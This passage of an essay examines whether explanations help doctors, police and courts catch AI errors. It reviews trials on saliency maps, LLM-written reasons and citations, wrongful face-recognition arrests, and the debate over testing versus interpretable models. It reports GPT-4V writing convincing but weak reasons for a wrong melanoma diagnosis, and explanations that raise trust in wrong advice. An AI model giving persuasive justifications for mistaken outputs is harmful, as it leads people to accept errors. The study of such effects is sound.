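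For two patients the clinicians worked without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. For six others they saw a model's ratings. Three sets of ratings came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. About half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map of the X-ray with each rating. These are the changes from 73.0%, in percentage points:

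| Model | Rating only | Rating and saliency map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, but this gain could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

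The maps could have alerted clinicians to the bias because they highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician had to realise that a bright patch over a bone meant the model was responding to age, and each clinician saw only three biased ratings. An auditor who goes through hundreds of maps might notice that they keep highlighting bones. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

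### Explanations that raised confidence or accuracy

Some explanations are much easier for a doctor to read. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for signs from a dermatologist's checklist and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the signs and outlines them on the picture. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation.

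The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, a difference that could be chance. But with the explanation, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system's by about 18%. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9% of the time with the explanation and 63% without it. That difference could also be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors.

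The system also showed how certain it was of each prediction. The clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones, so even this simple warning had no visible effect on trust.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from a comparable experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

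Two later studies are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the melanoma system was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well, a statistically significant gain. However, they all saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so the second look may account for some of the gain. The researchers think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

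The other study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned radiologists to different kinds of help from a language model. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who received a comparison of several possible diagnoses. This is good evidence that some forms of explanation can improve diagnosis. But these averages cover all cases, so they don't show whether the radiologists caught more of the model's mistakes.

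### How an explanation can raise the average and hide errors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Each person made a decision with and without AI for every photograph. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its diagnosis in one of four forms, and their accuracy changed by these percentage points:

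| What the participant saw | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures of the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right ten times out of twelve, they still produced the best average:

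average gain = (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7 points

The same calculation gives about 4.7 points for the diagnosis alone. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the written reasons would give higher average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the form of explanation that left people worst at catching errors.

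A separate image classifier made the diagnoses, and the language model, GPT-4V, received each one and wrote reasons for it. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This sounds like something a dermatologist would say, and asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay person had little chance of seeing that the justification was weak.

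*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same imbalance in a different experiment. Natural-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They made no real difference to the share of wrong advice that participants overrode, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

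### How much expertise protects

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with the predictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' training protected them from being misled.

That conclusion needs a large qualification. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more convincing. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right.

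The physicians also gained least from the written reasons. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points when they saw the reasons and by 25.8 points when they saw only the diagnosis, though this difference could be due to chance. The written reasons did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague.

Automation bias can be strong even in experienced specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment didn't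 test whether explanations reduce this bias.

Some cases are also hard for everybody. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave 247 physicians difficult sepsis cases. Without AI, they chose an optimal treatment only 47.1% of the time. A physician facing such a case has little basis for questioning the AI's advice, even if the reasons for it are clear.

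Rejecting the AI's advice can also be a mistake. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) describes a comparison of 652 physicians with several AI systems across nine diagnostic categories. The best system was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for dermatologists with less than a year's experience and 74.2% for experts with more than ten years'. A beginner who always followed that system would do better on average than one who ignored it. Xu and colleagues found that lay people who deferred completely to the AI had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), so the people with the most to gain from the AI were also the least able to notice its mistakes.

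### Whether the person decides first

A hospital could ask its doctors to record a diagnosis before the software displays its own, which should reduce the software's influence on what they see. Xu and colleagues tested the idea by randomly assigning participants to decide first or to see the AI's suggestion first. They report in their summary that seeing the suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong.

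The detailed results are less clear. Once everyone had received the same information, the two orders produced about the same overall accuracy. Seeing the AI first increased the share of lay people who deferred completely by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. For physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, among those who read written reasons. The measure is also rough, because lay people counted as deferring completely if they got both of the only two cases where the AI was wrong incorrect, which they could do without deferring at all.

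*AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference materials. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer seems a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and leaves a record of what they thought, but these studies don't show that it prevents many errors.

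### Reasons that the reader can check

Doctors who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still abandon a correct decision if the AI's evidence looks convincing enough. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. They then read CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported those answers, and could change their own.

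Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Citations had a strong connection with both kinds of change:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
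| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The second row has only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. The questions with persuasive but misleading sources may have been harder. Still, these physicians had read the sources and judged them, so they were not accepting answers without checking. A system can cite a textbook accurately even when the passage doesn't settle the doctor's question, so a doctor who checks the citation may wrongly feel that they have checked the diagnosis.

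Another approach is to send the reader back to the patient's own data. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, six of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. Half the participants could open a card that told them which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no extra verdict, confidence figure or saliency map.

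When the AI was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between its recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the X-ray, compared with 4.3, and rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2%. Each group made about 168 such decisions, so the difference in rejections is roughly nine decisions, and the researchers don't claim that the card improved diagnosis. But the card made people check more, and of these designs, I would most like to see this one tested in a larger trial.

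The card differs from the other explanations because the reader can use it without trusting the AI. A doctor can look at the angle of the lung and see whether it is blunted. Jabbour's clinicians had to work out what a bright patch meant, and Xu's lay participants couldn't judge how much asymmetry is too much. An explanation seems most likely to expose an error when it points to something in the case that the reader has the knowledge and time to assess.

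### Officers who treated a match as proof

None of these trials tested explanations on police officers or face examiners, so their figures can't be applied directly to policing. Officers also have a different task from doctors. When they check a face match, they have no patient to examine more closely, but they can look for evidence that has nothing to do with the face.

Police officers have often failed to check face recognition results against other evidence. The Washington Post examined records from 23 US police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without having independent evidence that connected them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", although the software only ranks faces by similarity. By then, at least eight Americans were known to have been wrongfully arrested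 after a face recognition match, and police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

Police can miss a check as easy as comparing a suspect's height and weight with the witness's description. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams that April after software suggested him as a possible match for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, but police included his photograph in a set they showed her, and she picked it out. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

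An explanation of why the software found the two faces similar would not have revealed this mistake, because the faces may have been similar. It might even have made the match more convincing, as the written reasons did for Xu's lay participants. The useful information was his height, which the software did not have. Even the woman's identification was weak confirmation, because the software had selected whose face she would see. The New Jersey court gave the same reason in Arteaga's case.

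These cases can't show how often officers catch a wrong match, because a suspect whom police rule out after a phone call rarely makes the news. But they suggest that a rule against arresting anyone without independent evidence would protect people better than a fuller explanation of the match would. Many of the departments the Post examined already had such a rule, so somebody also has to enforce it.

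### The gun alert in Baltimore County

Sometimes a person recognises the error and the harm happens anyway. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, raised an alert about him when he was holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, handcuffed him and searched him.

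Before the police arrived, Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image and passed it to the school system's safety team, according to the company. The safety team found no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said afterwards that its system had worked as designed.

The safety team had the picture itself, the best kind of evidence for checking the alert, and reached the right answer. A box around the packet or a sentence about its shape would have added nothing. The correction failed because it didn't reach the person who was about to involve the police. A school could prevent that failure by sending every cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and by having whoever calls the police first confirm that the alert is still active.

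## Would thorough testing make explanations unnecessary?

Explanations have a mixed record of helping doctors catch wrong answers, and the trials have not included police officers. A regulator could reasonably ask for proof that a model's answers are right, rather than for explanations. Several philosophers, doctors and lawyers think medicine should take this approach. Their opponents make one argument about safety and another about rights.

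### The arguments step by step

The argument for testing instead of explanations runs roughly as follows:

1. A patient needs the right answer, with or without the reason for it.
2. A good trial can show how often a model is right, even if nobody knows why.
3. Post-hoc explanations don't reliably show why a model gave an answer, so they add little to a trial and may mislead.
4. A duty to explain would keep some of the most accurate models out of use.
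5. Regulators should therefore require trials and not explanations.

The reply about safety is:

1. Every model will meet cases that no test covered.
2. Experts can find some of its faults in advance if they can read its rule.
3. A readable model is usually about as accurate as an unreadable one.
4. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for serious decisions.

The reply about rights doesn't depend on accuracy:

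1. People may contest a decision that harms them, even if the system is usually right.
2. They can't do so without knowing what the decision was based on.
3. Whoever made the decision therefore owes them reasons.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made the case for testing in 2019, arguing that medicine knows too little about causes to insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by following convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. London says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients in some other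 way.

London's examples show that a trial can establish a treatment's benefit without identifying its mechanism. But aspirin made next year will contain the same molecule, whereas a retrained model may keep its accuracy and rely on different features, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Even an unchanged model can fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. A trial therefore supports one version of a model, under conditions like those of the trial. London accepts much of this, and wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks it has been validated for and hospitals to keep checking it as conditions change.

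How much a model helps patients depends on how doctors act on its answers as well as on its accuracy. A slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors understood it better and used it well. London's proposal allows for this too, since he asks for trials that compare models with standard care and measure what happens to patients.

The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective is a harder case for his argument. He replies that the model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another decision without testing it for that. But no hospital could ethically have run that test, and the researchers in the 1990s found the problem without one, by reading a rule.

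Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also give trials priority over explanations. They compare medical AI to a drug that a doctor trusts because the FDA approved it, although she has never read the trial data. However, they note that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A regulator that gave up explanations would therefore need to require trials, or it would have neither.

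### What the critics of post-hoc explanations accept

Both camps distrust post-hoc explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current methods can't justify a decision about a single patient. Babic and colleagues say these methods give "ersatz understanding", because a second algorithm only approximates what the first one did. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation.

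Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is at least as critical, although she wants models that people can understand. A simple explanatory model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one answer in ten. Even when the two agree, they may use different features. In American data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanatory model could use race to imitate a risk score that never uses race directly.

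Rudin goes further and says that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. That is true when a simple model stands in for a complicated one, but a narrower statement, such as "Without the 2019 arrest the score would have been medium", can be exactly true of a network with a million weights. Anyone with a working copy of the network can check it by running the case again without the arrest.

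The critics of post-hoc explanations also see a use for them in research. Babic and colleagues say researchers may use several approximations of a model to generate hypotheses, which they then test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. DeGrave used his counterfactual images in much the same way. The critics therefore object mainly to making explanations a condition of sale and to doctors relying on them for individual patients.

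### What a readable model costs in accuracy

If an interpretable model is as accurate as any other, nobody has to choose between the two. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, particularly for tables of data with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. She gives two main examples:

- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an unreadable model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data. An additive model by her own team won a prize.
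- When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

The pneumonia results support the same conclusion, since the additive model did slightly better than the methods that combine many trees. Rudin also cites the three-line rule that matched COMPAS, but this is weaker evidence because, by her own account, experts designed COMPAS and people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison suggests that secrecy doesn't improve accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether complexity does.

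Rudin suspects that accurate simple models are common because a limited set of data often allows many different formulas to fit about equally well. The more varied these formulas are, the likelier it is that a simple one is among them. To find it, a computer can search for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it prevents at least one error per 100 cases. Such searches can be very slow, but this one took less than a minute on the Florida records used to study COMPAS.

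The evidence for images is thinner. Rudin describes a network that stores typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and compares parts of each new picture with them:

score for a species = sum of (weight × similarity to each typical part)

The comparisons explain the network's answer faithfully because the network calculates its answer from them. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But her own group helped develop them, she illustrates them with a bird rather than a medical image, and the result is too old to show whether the same holds for the large medical image models now in use. The comparisons also share a weakness of saliency maps, because a dermatologist can't tell from "this mole resembles that melanoma" which quality of the two moles matched.

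Babic and colleagues expect accuracy on images and genetic data to fall if regulators accept only models that can be explained well, though they give no figures. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* also states that readable models can't adequately describe many real problems. It cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives the best results on average.

The word "interpretable" is also a problem because, according to *No silver bullet*, it has no rigorous definition, and even models that people call interpretable need explaining. A list of three rules is clearly readable, but a list of 200 may not be, and a law would have to set a cutoff.

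Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an unreadable model from certain serious decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker law seems worthwhile because it avoids most of the argument about definitions and would let a hospital see how much accuracy, if any, it gains from an unreadable model.

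### Cases that no test has covered

A large trial can say very little about a small group. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have asthma, and the model makes no mistakes with those 20. Its true error rate for asthmatic patients could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A trial gives no direct evidence about the kinds of patients it leaves out. Explanations can help researchers decide whom to enrol, though they don't fill this gap by themselves, since audits miss faults too. If the model's curve for asthma shows risk falling when it should rise, the next test should include many more asthmatic patients.

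Some developers build readable models for this reason. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* concerns rules for treating children with blunt torso injuries. The developers considered only rules with fewer than ten steps, because they worried that an unreadable model might fail for unknown reasons at a new hospital and because they wanted doctors to be able to apply the rule on the spot.

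Another answer is to keep testing after the model goes into use. In a January 2026 opinion piece in Mint, a lawyer argues that AI should "prove" its performance through outcomes instead of explaining itself. He proposes fixed limits that a system must never cross, continuous monitoring, and people who can step in. This could work well in a hospital that learns within days whether a patient had pneumonia. But it would find some faults only after they had harmed someone, and it needs a reliable record of the right answers.

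### Where a trial is rarely possible

Police and courts often have no such record. A laboratory can test face recognition on photographs of known people, but that doesn't test the arrests police make using it. A court system could show risk scores to only some judges, but nobody would learn whether the people who were imprisoned would have reoffended if released.

Even a well-established error rate wouldn't settle a defendant's claim that a program is wrong about him. If the program is right about 980 of 1,000 people, the 20 it gets wrong are also told it is 98% accurate. A patient is a single case too, but she usually has good reason to choose the treatment with the best odds, because she receives both the benefit and the risk. Someone who goes to prison because of a wrong score gains nothing from the 980 correct ones.

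Some medical decisions put patients in a position much like a defendant's. For software that detects irregular heartbeats, Babic and colleagues think accuracy matters most. But if a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used a model to decide who gets one, Babic and colleagues would want an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the patients are competing and the procedure has to be fair.

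Rudin adds two problems that arise in court however accurate the score is on average. First, a judge has to combine the score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already reflects it. Second, staff make typing errors. If a questionnaire has 130 answers and staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. If, as the vendor says, the risk score uses only six inputs, about 6% of questionnaires will have a mistake that could affect it. Even then, the defendants affected can correct the mistakes only if they know which entries count.

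### Whether technical explanations let people contest a decision

Legal scholars often defend explanations as a way to contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes Vredenburgh's influential version of this view, which bases the right to an explanation on people's ability to make informed arguments for their own interests. The AI Act's preamble similarly connects explainability to the right of defence and the presumption of innocence.

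Even if people have this right, a SHAP chart may not satisfy it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy a transparency rule on paper but give people nothing they can use. He writes about credit, where a lender might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. That figure describes the model, but the applicant also needs to know whether the lender was entitled to count age against him. Górski therefore wants lenders to give a legal justification as well.

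Górski is right that a percentage doesn't justify anything. But the applicant could hardly allege age discrimination without first learning that the model used his age, and Górski himself lists this as a benefit of technical explanations. If a legal justification were enough on its own, a lender could write a plausible one after the fact that had no connection to what the model did. That wouldn't meet the CJEU's demand for the procedure "actually applied".

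Other scholars disagree about how much the law achieves. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal and machine reasoning are so different that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading. *Déjà vu?* concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the protection people already have under the GDPR.

The most precise criticism is in Freiesleben, Meding and König's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan. This looks absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but it may still be right about this one. The paper proves that three common types of explanation, including counterfactuals, have this limitation even when the person's sense of what is absurd is correct.

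They then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first comes from training many models in the same way, changing only choices such as the random seed. If 70 of 100 equally good models rate a prisoner high-risk and 30 rate him low-risk, then whichever rating his record really supports, at least 30 models are wrong:

chance that the decision is wrong ≥ smaller of the two shares = 30%

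This assumes that his record is accurate and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the model that was used. A 30% chance of error seems a good reason for a person to review the case, though it doesn't prove that the rating was wrong.

The second kind is a factual error that would change the result if corrected. To show such an error, people need to see the data used about them and try other values in the model. Eric Loomis could see his 21 answers about his criminal record, but he could not find out whether changing one would have lowered his score.

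The third kind is evidence that the model didn't use, such as dated drafts from a student whose work software flags for cheating. Trevis Williams's height is another example. He could point it out without knowing how the software compared faces, but he needed someone to listen before the arrest.
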